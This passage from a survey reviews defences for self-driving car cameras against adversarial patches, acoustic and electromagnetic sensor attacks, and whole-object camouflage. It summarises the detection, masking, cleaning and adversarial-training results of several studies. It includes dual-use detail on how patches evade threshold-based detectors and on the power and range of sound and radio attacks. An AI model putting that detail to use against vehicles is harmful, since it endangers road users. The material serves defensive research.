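*Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) presents Z-Mask, which searches for the trace a patch leaves inside the perception network. It works with convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. These numbers, called activations, measure how strongly each place matches the filter. The first, or shallow, layers respond to edges and textures and have fine grids, while deep layers respond to larger structures and have coarser grids. Rossolini and colleagues observed that patches cause medium to high activations in shallow layers, and that these grow stronger in deep layers.

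Z-Mask has four steps:

1. **Compare with clean images.** The designers run 500 clean images through the network and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel. For a new image, Z-Mask converts each activation h into a z-score, z = (h − μ)/σ. If a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, an activation of 1.7 has a z-score of 6.
2. **Keep contiguous regions.** Z-Mask averages the z-scores over large windows, then over smaller ones, and multiplies the results together. Leaving out some resizing, the rule is a₀ = 1 and aᵢ = Aᵢ(z) × aᵢ₋₁ / max|aᵢ₋₁|, where Aᵢ is the average over windows of the i-th size. A single z-score of 6 among 99 zeros averages 0.06, while a patch that fills the window with threes averages 3. The large windows find the general area and the small ones sharpen its outline. Averaging the absolute values of the last result over all channels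 gives one heatmap per layer.
3. **Combine shallow and deep layers.** Z-Mask takes the highest value at each point across the shallow heatmaps to form a map S, and does the same for a set that includes the deep layers to form a map D. S has sharp edges but also lights up over harmless objects. D is blurry but better at telling attacks apart, because high activations from harmless regions tend not to reach the deep layers. Z-Mask therefore uses D to filter S: m = T₂(S × T₁(D)). T₁ and T₂ are soft thresholds, each of the form T(v) = sigmoid(w₂ tanh(w₁v + b₁) + b₂), which turn any value into a number between 0 and 1.
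4. **Decide and mask.** Z-Mask computes a score d = Σ(S × D × m) / Σm, the average strength of the two maps within the suspicious region. If d exceeds a threshold, Z-Mask raises an alarm and blanks every pixel where m is above 0.5. Otherwise it leaves the image alone.

The two soft thresholds have eight adjustable numbers in total. Rossolini and colleagues fitted these on images with known patches, including some weakened to resemble printed ones. With so few numbers to fit, Z-Mask has little capacity to memorise particular patches. However, when Z-Mask masks an image, the network has to process it again.

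### How much Z-Mask recovers

In their main test, Rossolini and colleagues evaluated three segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. They digitally inserted patches into 500 images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. The largest patch, 600 by 300 pixels, covered 8.6% of the image. They excluded the patch's own pixels from the score, so any loss of mIoU reflects errors elsewhere in the scene.

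| Network | Clean image | Random pattern, no defence | Adversarial patch, no defence | Adversarial patch, Z-Mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiseNet | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.220 | 0.621 |
| DDRNet | 0.778 | 0.761 | 0.532 | 0.691 |
| ICNet | 0.785 | 0.746 | 0.430 | 0.747 |

Z-Mask recovered 86% of the score BiseNet lost to the patch and 65% of the score DDRNet lost. Some of the remaining loss is hard to avoid because even a random pattern of the same size lowers the score by covering part of the scene. On clean images, Z-Mask lowered scores by at most 0.003. MaskNet, a rival defence that trains a separate network to produce the mask, did almost as well on the attacked DDRNet (0.689) but lowered its score on clean images from 0.778 to 0.739. The loss on clean images matters more for a car because it will drive past very few patches in its lifetime.

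Every patch in this test set off Z-Mask's alarm. For printed patches, the team compared APRICOT, a collection of over 1,000 photographs that each contain one, with 1,000 ordinary photographs. The AUC was 0.986 with one object detector and 0.987 with another, so an ordinary photograph scored higher than an attacked one in about 1.4% of pairs. The photographs showed everyday scenes, not driving footage. The attacked and ordinary photographs also came from different collections, which may explain some of the separation. The team left out a third object detector because it shrinks its input so much that the printed patches occupied only a few pixels and had no effect.

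### Attackers who know about Z-Mask

An attacker with full knowledge of Z-Mask can calculate how each pixel of a patch affects the mask, because every step up to m is a smooth function. Rossolini and colleagues built two such attacks. One tries to spoil the mask, so that it misses the patch or covers other parts of the scene. The other tries to keep the score d below the alarm threshold. Both minimise a weighted sum:

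α × (loss for fooling the network) + (1 − α) × (loss for fooling Z-Mask)

Rossolini and colleagues tried eleven values of α against DDRNet. Patches that escaped detection entirely did almost no harm to the segmentation, and no value of α made the attack more damaging than the ordinary attacks. They explain that a patch changes the output through high activations, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the attack.

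These results are encouraging, but they rest on two attack designs, both from the people who designed the defence. A different search might find patches that work by slightly raising many activations. The team says it is unclear why some layers react to patches more than others, so no theory rules such patches out. The results also apply only to convolutional networks. Transformers, which relate every part of an image to every other part, would need separate tests.

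### Saliency and entropy

An earlier defence, *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), tests how a suspicious region affects the network's labels for other images. It computes a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the network's decision. It then cuts out the region that contributed most and pastes it onto a set of clean images. If this changes most of their labels to the same one, the region may be a patch. A large ordinary object can have the same effect by covering everything else, so SentiNet also pastes a meaningless pattern of the same shape to measure the effect of covering alone.

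The method needs no training or attack examples in advance. It targets patches that attackers can reuse in many scenes, because such a patch should also change the labels the network gives the clean images. However, the network has to process all those images to check one suspicious region, which adds work for a car's computer.

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look only at the image and need no access to the network. They slide a small window across the image and compute the entropy of the pixel values inside it:

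H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of pixels with value k. A window of one uniform grey has an entropy of 0, and one in which all 256 brightness levels are equally common has an entropy of 8. The patches that the team examined had a mean entropy at least 30% higher than crops from ordinary photographs. When the team ran a standard attack algorithm from a uniform image, the entropy of the patch soon passed that of natural images and approached that of random noise.

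There was still some overlap, because foliage and busy streets have high entropy too. Jedi therefore adjusts its threshold to each image:

threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy in clean images. The designer sets w₁ based on how many false alarms are tolerable, and w₂ depends on the current image. Jedi then discards scattered fragments, which usually come from natural edges. A small network trained on typical patch shapes reconstructs a full outline from the remaining fragments, and an inpainting algorithm fills it with colours from the surrounding pixels.

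In three of four tests, Jedi outlined 87% to 93% of patches with an overlap score above 0.5. The share fell to 38.8% for patches that imitate natural pictures. Yet Jedi reversed up to 76% of the successful attacks that used these patches, and up to 94% of those that used ordinary ones. Covering part of a patch may therefore be enough to disable it.

### Contrast at several scales

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, measure contrast with a wavelet transform, which separates fine detail from coarse detail while recording where each occurs. The transform divides a greyscale image into blocks of two by two pixels. For a block with values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it computes three differences:

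- (b + d − a − c)/2, between right and left
- (c + d − a − b)/2, between bottom and top
- (a + d − b − c)/2, between the diagonals

The block's contrast is the square root of the sum of their squares. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a uniform block has a contrast of 0 and a black-and-white checkerboard has a contrast of 1. The transform then replaces each block with one value, (a + b + c + d)/2, and repeats the process on the smaller image to measure coarser detail. After smoothing, the defence flags any area whose contrast at level i exceeds 0.17 × 2ⁱ⁻¹. It combines the flagged areas from all levels and blurs them.

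An attacker can work out what these thresholds miss. If every pixel of a patch is within e of mid-grey, the contrast inside the patch at level i cannot exceed 2ⁱe. A patch with e = 0.085 therefore does not cross the threshold at any level, except perhaps at its border. Zhang and colleagues tried such low-contrast patches on an object detector detecting people. The detector's average precision fell to 58.8%, compared with 72% under two other attacks designed to defeat the defence.

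To close this gap, they combined the blurring with an adversarially trained object detector. The combination scored at least 88.0% against all three attacks and 96.1% on clean images. They argue that a low-contrast patch amounts to a small perturbation, which adversarial training prepares a network to handle. This argument has a gap, so the evidence for the combination is its test results. The training covered changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, and a mid-grey patch on a black jacket changes the pixels by far more.

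Those results are weaker for attacks that cover more of a person. Average precision was 62.0% for patches on T-shirts and 54.6% for camouflage patterns covering all the clothing. In videos of people wearing adversarial clothes designed without any defence in mind, adversarial training alone scored 99% to 100%, so blurring could barely improve the score.

The method is fast enough to be worth considering for a car. One level of masking raised processing time from 22.5 to 23.3 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. The full method runs the object detector on four versions of the image and took 56.8 milliseconds, slightly too long for 20 frames per second. The images were 416 pixels wide, much smaller than those from a car's cameras.

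### Networks trained to recognise patches

A developer can also train a network on examples of patches instead of searching for a general trace. Segment and Complete trains a segmentation network to mark the pixels of a patch, then completes the marked area into a full shape and removes it. PatchZero also finds the patch region and blanks it. NAPGuard trains an object detector whose only class is "patch".

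Zhang and colleagues tested several of these defences, though not PatchZero, on the same task of finding people. They attacked each defence with knowledge of how it worked. The table gives average precision against patches attached to people in photographs:

| Defence | Ordinary object detector | Object detector with adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.0% | 55.5% |
| Segment and Complete | 57.7% | 55.5% |
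| NAPGuard | 47.0% | 82.1% |
| Jedi | 64.4% | 72.0% |
| Wavelet contrast | 58.8% | 88.0% |

Segment and Complete helped the ordinary object detector but made no difference to the sturdier one. The sturdier detector scored 55.5% both with and without the defense, identical to the second decimal place, which suggests that the segmentation network found nothing to remove. Patches that can defeat a sturdier detector may look too different from the ones the network was trained on.

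The comparison probably makes some of the older defences look better than they are. The attacks on Jedi and on Segment and Complete left the defence out of the calculation of how to improve the patch, and a more exact calculation might do more damage. Jedi also reduced the average precision of one object detector, YOLOv8, from 66.3% to 49.3% on clean images, which is too large a loss for a car because it would occur on every ordinary drive.

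Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured how well attack detectors work on types of patch they weren't trained on. They used ten types of patch and trained classifiers to decide whether a whole image contained one. Tested on the type it was trained on, the best classifier was right about 99% of the time. When they trained on one type and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 80% on one set of photographs and 77% on another. Random guessing would score 50% if half the images were clean.

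The classifier that did best on familiar patches was among those whose scores fell most on new ones. A developer who chose a detector by its score on known patches could therefore pick a poor one, and Kumar and Agarwal warn of "a false sense of security". Adding image noise, which a camera might produce at night, lowered scores by another 5 to 6 percentage points. Training on a single type of patch makes the test harsh, because a carmaker would train on many. But all ten types came from one published collection, and a real attacker's patch could differ more from those used in training.

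### Several patches and many thresholds

Z-Mask and Jedi both compare a measurement with thresholds derived from clean images. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, argue that this makes the defenses brittle, because the best threshold depends on the network, the images and the attack, and an attacker can aim just below it. *Saliuitl* (2025) makes the same criticism. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also point out that most tests used a single patch per object, although an attacker could use several.

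SpaNN measures how the pattern of activations changes as a threshold rises. It adds up the channels of the network's first convolutional layer into a single map M. For each of 20 thresholds β, from 0 to 0.95, it marks every point where M is at least β times the map's maximum. A clustering algorithm then groups neighbouring marked points. A patch produces dense clusters, whereas activations in a clean image are more evenly spread. At each threshold, SpaNN records four numbers: the number of marked points, the number of clusters, the average distance between points within a cluster, and how much that distance varies. A small network turns these 80 numbers into a suspicion score.

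SpaNN was trained only on images with a single patch, but it worked as well or better on images with several. In photographs of people, it classified images as clean or attacked with 90.2% accuracy for one patch per person and 95.1% for two, while Jedi fell from 68.9% to 62.3%. On photographs of everyday objects with four patches, SpaNN scored 97.3% and Jedi 80.0%. Another defence, Themis, covers one dense region of activations at a time and checks whether the output changes. With one patch, Themis scored 97.7%, slightly better than SpaNN, but with four it dropped to 57.8%, presumably because the uncovered patches kept working.

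SpaNN can also detect a patch that has not yet fooled the model. Jedi and Themis, as tested here, raised an alarm only if covering a region changed the output, so on most failed attacks they did little better than guessing. SpaNN could in principle warn an approaching car before the patch is close enough to work.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues then optimised patches to fool the object detector and SpaNN together. As they gave more weight to evading SpaNN, the patches lost their effect on the object detector faster than SpaNN lost its ability to detect them. The same patches, though not designed to evade Jedi or Themis, also got past both more often than those defences' own papers would suggest. They did not test Z-Mask, but its own paper's results against informed attackers may also overstate its robustness.

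SpaNN detects patches but does not locate them, so a car would need another method to mask them. Its running time does not depend on the number of patches, and using 10 thresholds gave nearly the same accuracy as 20 with about half the computation. Its tests, like those of Jedi and the wavelet method, used ordinary photographs rather than driving footage.

### What to put in place of the patch

Blanking a region removes the patch but leaves a hole, which can cause errors in a network that wasn't trained on images with holes. Repainting the region makes the image look normal again but may add things that aren't there. In *REVIVE*, Choudhry and Das (2026) compared several ways of repairing driving images. They simulated paint, stickers and mud on the camera lens by covering 10% to 30% of each image, but masking an adversarial patch leaves the same kind of hole to fill. They ran an object detector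 on each repaired image and compared its output with the output for the clean image. Recall is the share of detections in the clean image that the detector found again in the repaired one, and an extra detection is one in the repaired image with no match in the clean image.

| Repair | Recall | Extra detections per image | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.588 | 0.4 | – |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | 0.339 | 1.4 | 8.6 s |
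| LaMa, a network trained to fill holes | 0.667 | 0.2 | 170 ms |
| Telea, a simple inpainting algorithm | 0.607 | 0.4 | 8 ms |
| Pixels copied from an aligned clean image | 0.967 | 0.1 | 0.8 ms |

The image generator harmed detection more than the dirt did. After it ran on 400 images, excluding those with only scattered specks, the object detector missed 1,257 objects and reported 566 that had no match in the clean images. Either error could be dangerous in a car. The generator may replace a masked pedestrian with empty road if that is the most plausible filling, or it may add a pedestrian who isn't there, which may make the car brake unnecessarily. Leaving the region blank at least lets later modules recognize that the car has no information about that part of the scene, which they could not do after a convincing repair.

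Copying from a clean image worked best, but the test used the original version of the same image, which a moving car would not have. When Choudhry and Das shifted the copied pixels by 2 pixels, recall fell to 0.802, and at 10 pixels it was 0.618, little better than no repair. A roadside sign 20 metres ahead can move 7.5 pixels between frames, as in the earlier billboard example, so a car copying from the previous frame would have to realign it carefully. The previous frame would also contain the same sticker or poster, unless the pattern had just appeared, as when a hacked billboard changes its picture.

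Choudhry and Das added a quality check that rejects a repair if it loses detections, adds extra ones or departs too far from the structure of the clean image. The check raised recall for REVIVE's automatic choice of repair method from 0.304 to 0.608, slightly above the score for no repair, and rejected about three quarters of the repairs. The check too needs the clean original. They suggest that a car could use earlier frames and other sensors instead, but have not tested this.

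Attackers may also exploit masking. If a high-contrast pattern around a pedestrian or a stop sign can make the defence erase the object, the attacker does not have to fool the object detector. Zhang and colleagues found that when their method includes coarse detail, it can blur out a whole person, especially someone far away who occupies few pixels. They consider false alarms on clothing a minor problem, because an object detector rarely needs the pattern on a shirt to recognise a person.

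To fix this, they run the object detector on the unmodified image as well as the blurred versions and keep the boxes from all of them. The detector then misses a pedestrian only if it misses them in every version. But a false object detected in the unmodified image also survives, even if blurring removes it from the other versions. Their tests on object detectors used attacks that hide people, where merging the boxes clearly helps. Against a patch that makes the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, this design would have to rely on adversarial training alone, and if that failed, the car would brake without cause.

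## Perturbations spread over the whole image: detection, cleaning and robust training

Masking works only if the car can do without the part of the image that the perturbation covers. If an attacker slightly changes every pixel, blurs the whole picture or draws coloured strips across it, masking the affected area would leave the car without a usable image. A defence must instead flag the whole frame, clean it, or rely on a perception network that tolerates the change. How much a car needs such defences depends on whether anyone can produce these changes outside a laboratory.

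### How an attacker could reach the whole frame

An attacker needs a way into the car to tamper with its camera feed. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* names vehicle-to-everything networks as a possible route. Cars use these networks to exchange messages with each other and with roadside equipment. The networks do not normally carry the camera images a car uses to drive, so the attacker would still have to get from the radio link to the camera data.

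The changes in that paper are almost invisible. On daytime images they made one driving network plan a collision, leave the road or stray too far from its lane in 87% of attempts. But each altered frame took about 6.7 seconds to compute, and a camera running at 20 frames per second records 134 frames in that time, so the attacker would need a single change, prepared in advance, that works on many frames. Ordinary computer security can block changes made between the camera and the computer. If the camera attaches a cryptographic code to each frame, the computer can reject any frame that was altered.

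An attacker can use sound to blur the picture without any access to the car's data. Many cameras have an image stabiliser, which measures shaking with motion sensors and shifts the lens or the image to compensate. Each sensor contains a moving mass, which vibrates when hit by sound at its natural frequency. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that never happened. If the false reading is a rotation of ω radians per second and the exposure lasts T seconds, the picture turns by ωT radians during the exposure. With a false reading of 0.5 radians per second and an exposure of 0.01 seconds, a point 500 pixels from the centre smears over 2.5 pixels. Longer exposures at night would smear it further.

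In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues tested this in 2021 on a smartphone mounted in a moving car, with a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from the phone. An object detector missed the chosen person or car in 98% of frames. Attempts to create a false object worked in 44% of frames, and attempts to change a label worked in 43%. Each figure comes from four five-second videos. At 10 watts, the sound could disturb the phone's sensors from 1.1 metres away.

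Ji and colleagues did not test the built-in cameras of a self-driving car, and they say it is unclear which products are at risk. A camera without a motion-sensing stabiliser is immune to this attack. For other cameras, they suggest wrapping the motion sensors in sound-absorbing material, filtering the sensors' signal, or adding a microphone to detect the attack.

Electromagnetic interference enters through the cable between the image sensor and the computer because the cable acts as an antenna. Corrupted data appear as noisy dots, and lost rows of pixels disrupt colour reconstruction, producing coloured strips. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports that researchers have written patterns of their choice into images from CCD sensors, which are common in science and industry. The effects on the far more widespread CMOS sensors are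 cruder, but they could still change the apparent colour of a traffic light. *Anti-ESIA* (2024) cites earlier studies in which interference made a car's perception network miss obstacles ahead.

The range in published camera tests is very short. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced strips with 3 watts from 5 centimetres away, but none at 20 centimetres. Local law and their amplifier limited their power. In open space, doubling the distance takes four times the power, so the same effect at one metre would need about 1,200 watts with the same antenna. That rule is only a rough guide at such short distances, and a directional antenna would need less power. Shielding helps, but earlier studies disturbed devices that met the usual standards for electromagnetic interference.

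None of these routes looks easy against a moving car. Tampering with the feed gives the attacker the most control, but someone with that much access might find simpler ways to cause a crash, such as sending false steering commands. Sound and radio interference need equipment close to the camera, perhaps hidden on the car.

### An alarm inside the image sensor

Many image sensors already contain parts that could detect electromagnetic interference. These are a few columns of pixels under an opaque cover, which the camera uses to measure what it records in complete darkness. Interference can change the values of these pixels, but the scene cannot, because no light reaches them.

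Zhang and colleagues raise an alarm if the value of a covered pixel exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose the interference adds δ to the covered pixels in a row. The row escapes detection with probability N(θ − δ), where N(v) is the probability that ordinary noise stays at or below v. An attack that affects r rows escapes with probability

N(θ − δ)ʳ

if the rows are independent. Even if each row had a 90% chance of escaping, 100 rows would together have a chance of only 0.003%.

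In the tests, the standard deviation of the covered pixels' values averaged 1.5 without an attack and 40.4 with one. Applying a threshold to this value detected attacks with an AUC between 0.980 and 0.996 on four sensor models. The check took 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. It remained reliable at sensor temperatures from 14 to 50 °C, although a camera behind a windscreen in summer could get hotter.

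On one sensor, with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the detector missed 2.7% of attacked frames and flagged 2.7% of clean ones. At 30 frames per second, that would be about 2,900 false alarms an hour, so a car would have to combine several frames before reacting. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have about a 10⁻⁴⁷ chance of escaping detection in 30 consecutive frames. This holds only if the errors are independent, but a signal weak enough to escape in one frame will probably escape in the next.

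Manufacturers rarely give users access to the covered pixels, so the team imitated them by covering ordinary ones. The experiments also used simple radio waves in bursts of at least 6.7 milliseconds, a fifth of a frame. A more careful attacker might pause the signal during the microseconds when the sensor sends each row's covered pixels. Zhang and colleagues argue that this would fail because the sensor exposes one row while it reads out another, but they did not test such precise signals.

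### Driving under attack in the AD² study

The covered pixels cannot reveal blur caused by sound, or changes made to the data after it leaves the sensor. AD², the attack detector by Sahu and colleagues, covers all three routes with one network. To find out how much harm the attacks do, they first simulated them in CARLA:

- **Blur**, to imitate sound acting on the stabiliser.
- **Ghost objects**, faint traces of objects taken from other images, which make an object detector report things that are not there. Each colour value changes by at most 4 or 8 steps out of 255.
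- **Coloured strips**, to imitate electromagnetic interference at three levels of severity. The simulation method comes from *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025), which notes that real experiments are complex and expensive.

Two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, drove a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. Each collision with a vehicle multiplies the driving score by 0.6, each collision with a pedestrian by 0.5 and each red light the agent runs by 0.7, so an agent that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 36 out of 100. The table gives a selection of the results, with ghost objects at the 8-step limit and strips at the highest severity:

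| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | All | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects | All | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| Ghost objects | Every 11th | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Coloured strips | All | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Coloured strips | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur badly impaired both agents, and Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. The other differences are harder to interpret. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than without one, because it drove so cautiously on the undisturbed run that it ran out of time. Transfuser scored 100 when strips of the highest severity appeared in every fourth frame, but 21.6 when they appeared in every eleventh. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a strip happens to cover something important. The simulator is also partly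 random, and a single collision lowers the score by 40 points, so one score per setting on one route cannot rank the attacks reliably.

Very different failures can also receive similar scores. Under continuous strips, Transfuser got stuck after about 3 metres and had no penalised collisions. Its score was almost as low as in the run with 11 collisions, although it probably put other people in much less danger.

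### How AD² flags a frame

AD² uses the current and previous frames from three cameras that face left, ahead and right, with overlapping views. It works in four steps:

1. A small convolutional network reduces each of the six images to 64 numbers.
2. A transformer compares the three cameras, whose overlapping views should agree.
3. A second transformer compares the two moments, since a scene changes little in a twentieth of a second.
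4. A final layer labels the current frame as clean, blurred, containing ghost objects or containing strips.

Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on 11,210 samples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It labelled every test sample correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card. CyberDet, a larger network, took 0.26 milliseconds and was right 98.1% of the time.

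A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples could still have a false positive rate of up to 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second. Real roads could well produce more, because a bumpy surface or a wet lens also blurs the picture, and a network trained on simulated blur might mistake that blur for an attack.

The test used the same three attacks as the training, so AD² may have learned to recognize these attacks more than to judge consistency between images. It also flagged pairs in which both frames were attacked, even though such frames can be consistent with each other. Results from methods that learned only from clean images suggest how hard unfamiliar attacks might be. These methods detected all the blur, but their AUC was about 0.63 for strips and 0.5 for ghost objects, which is no better than guessing. Kumar and Agarwal's patch classifiers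 also did much worse on unfamiliar patches.

Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about AD². They argue that an adaptive attack would need extremely precise sound or radio signals, which background noise would disturb. This argument is plausible for blur and strips but less convincing for ghost objects, because an attacker who can insert those already controls the pixel values exactly.

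### Cleaning the image

Instead of raising an alarm, a car can process every frame in the hope of removing a perturbation while keeping the scene. This needs no decision about whether an attack is under way, but it also alters every clean frame. The common methods remove different things:

- **Median blurring** replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. This removes isolated extreme values and keeps most edges sharp.
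- **Gaussian smoothing** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which weakens all fine detail.
- **JPEG compression** describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, then stores the fine ones less precisely.
- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds colour values to fewer levels.
- **Randomisation** resizes or shifts the image, or adds noise, so that a carefully computed change no longer lines up with the network's calculations.

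Rounding often fails to erase small changes. Suppose the levels are 16 steps apart and the attacker adds 8 to every value. About half the values round back to their original level. The other half move up a whole level, so their change grows from 8 to 16. The average change is still 8, so an attack that relies on many small effects adding up can survive.

Diffusion purification uses an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. Chen and colleagues tested a version called DiffPIR, which alternates between two steps. First the generator estimates a clean image x₀. Then the method looks for the image x that minimises

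‖y − H(x)‖² + ρ‖x − x₀‖²

where y is the image from the camera and H describes how the clean image is assumed to have been degraded. The weight ρ sets the balance. If the result stays too close to y, it keeps the perturbation, and if it stays too close to x₀, it may contain details that the generator made up.

Chen and colleagues compared several of these methods with adversarial training. In the distance tests, the perturbation covered only the car ahead, so the results are indirect evidence about changes to the whole frame. The table gives the average error in estimated distance under their strongest attack. A positive error means the car ahead seemed farther away than it was, and a negative error means it seemed closer. The stop-sign column gives an object detector's average precision under a simpler attack, the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

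| Defence | Error within 20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Stop signs | Added time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | 72.7% | – |
| Median blurring | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | 85.5% | About 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.9 m | 0.9 m | 74.0% | About 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | 75.6% | About 20 ms |
| Diffusion purification | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 97.8% | 1–2 s |
| Adversarial training on four attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | 88.6% | None |

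Randomisation seems to work well at close range but causes large errors at long range. When the only disturbance was weak random noise, the average error at 60 to 80 metres was 0.14 metres without a defence and −24.2 metres with randomisation. A car using it might brake for traffic that is still far away. Chen and colleagues explain that a distant car occupies few pixels, so random changes easily destroy the details the network needs.

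Diffusion purification gave the best results on stop signs, but it would take one to two seconds to clean a frame, and a car recording 20 frames per second would capture 20 to 40 new ones in that time. The method also introduced an error of −5.3 metres at long range when the disturbance was only random noise. Even the simple methods use 20 of the 50 milliseconds available per frame.

### Adversarial training

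Adversarial training changes the network instead of the image, so it adds no delay while the car is driving. Developers look for the network settings θ, its internal weights, that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y the correct answer, f_θ(x + d) the output of the network with weights θ for the perturbed image, and L the loss, a measure of how wrong that output is. E is the average over the training data. The inner maximization finds the perturbation d within the bound ε that causes the greatest loss, and the outer minimization finds the weights that make this loss smallest on average. In practice, developers use an attack algorithm to find a damaging d for each image, adjust the weights to reduce the resulting loss, and repeat the search against the updated network. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly ten times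 as much computation as usual.

Training with this formula does not reward a network for resisting changes larger than ε, so protection weakens beyond that bound. Blurring the border between a black tyre and a white road marking can change a pixel by 100 steps, far more than a bound of 8. Even within the bound, the attack algorithm finds only some of the damaging changes, and the network may learn to resist only those.

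Chen and colleagues tested whether training an object detector on one attack protects it against others. Before this training, the detector's average precision on stop signs was 72.7% under the one-step attack. After training on a method that designs stickers for signs, it fell to 40.8%, so the defence made the detector more vulnerable to a different attack. Training on random noise raised the score to 89.3%, slightly above the 88.6% from training on a mixture of all four attacks.

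Training on the mixture gave more even protection, but under random noise the network underestimated distances of 60 to 80 metres by 43 metres on average. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training that favours nearby cars. Yet the network's average error at that range was below 1.5 metres under the three stronger attacks, so someone should repeat the measurement before drawing conclusions from it.

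They also tested contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same image similarly. It kept average precision on clean stop signs above 99%, but under the one-step attack the score rose only to 76–80%.

These figures probably overstate how robust the retrained networks are. Chen and colleagues trained on attacked images made in advance and did not generate new attacks as the network changed. The test images also seem to have been designed to fool the original network. An attacker with a copy of the retrained network could look for its remaining weaknesses.

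### Camouflage seen by several cameras

Some perturbations cover a whole object, so a defence that masks them also hides the object. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, designed a pattern for the entire body of a car. It targets systems that combine images from six cameras into a bird's-eye view, a single map of the surroundings seen from above. The team printed the pattern and stuck it on a full-size Audi. Four perception networks then missed the car in 42% to 64% of the cases in which they had detected it with normal paint.

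Cleaning did not help much in simulation. The average precision of BEVFormer-base, the network that the team used to design the pattern, was 0.618 for the car with normal paint and 0.191 with camouflage. Strong Gaussian smoothing raised precision for the camouflaged car only to 0.283, and JPEG compression lowered it to between 0.113 and 0.150. The heaviest compression gave the worst result, although the paper's text describes severe compression as slightly weakening the attack. Compression probably failed to help because the team designed the camouflage to vary smoothly, so it contains little of the fine detail that compression removes.

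Adversarial training worked much better. Lyu and colleagues made 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car, with different camera positions from those in the test, and trained the networks further on them:

| Network | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |
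| Lift-Splat-Shoot (segmentation) | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 |

The scores are average precision for the first three networks and overlap with the vehicle's true position for the last. BEVFormer-base regained almost all of the score it had lost, but the small version regained less than half and the tiny version about a quarter.

After training, the segmentation network did better on the camouflaged car than it had on the normal car before training. Resistance to the pattern cannot explain that, so the extra training probably also made the network better at recognising this model of car in the simulator. That would inflate the other recoveries too.

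Training and testing used the same camouflage, so the networks may have learned to recognise that particular pattern. The study did not test them on a different pattern or on one designed against the retrained networks. Designing the original pattern took about 20 hours on a single graphics card.

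## Warning signs in the output of segmentation and other perception tasks

The attack detectors described so far mostly examine the image, the image sensor or the network's inner layers. Others check the output of the perception network. After an attack, the network may assign unusually low confidence to its labels, or it may label the same pixels differently when it receives a different crop of the image. Its output may also conflict with that of another network processing the same frame. A car produces most of these outputs anyway, so the checks can require little extra computation. But snow, roadworks and unfamiliar objects can cause the same symptoms.

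### How unsure the network is

For each pixel, a segmentation network computes a probability for every class and chooses the most likely one. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, use these probabilities to detect attacks. Their main measure is the normalised entropy of a pixel:

E = −(1 / log C) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

where C is the number of classes and pₖ is the probability of class k. Jedi uses entropy to measure how varied the brightness is in a patch of the image, whereas here it measures how widely the network spreads its probabilities. Dividing by log C keeps the result between 0, for complete certainty, and 1, when all classes are equally likely.

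Suppose the classes are road, pavement and person. For a pixel with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum is 0.020 + 0.046 + 0.046 = 0.112. Dividing by log 3 (1.099) gives an entropy of 0.10. For probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the sum is 1.081 and the entropy is 0.98. The network labels both pixels as road, so the label map does not show this difference in entropy.

Maag and colleagues also use two simpler measures. One is the total probability of all the classes the network did not choose, and the other is the gap between the two most likely classes:

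| Probabilities | Entropy | Probability of other classes | Gap between top two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
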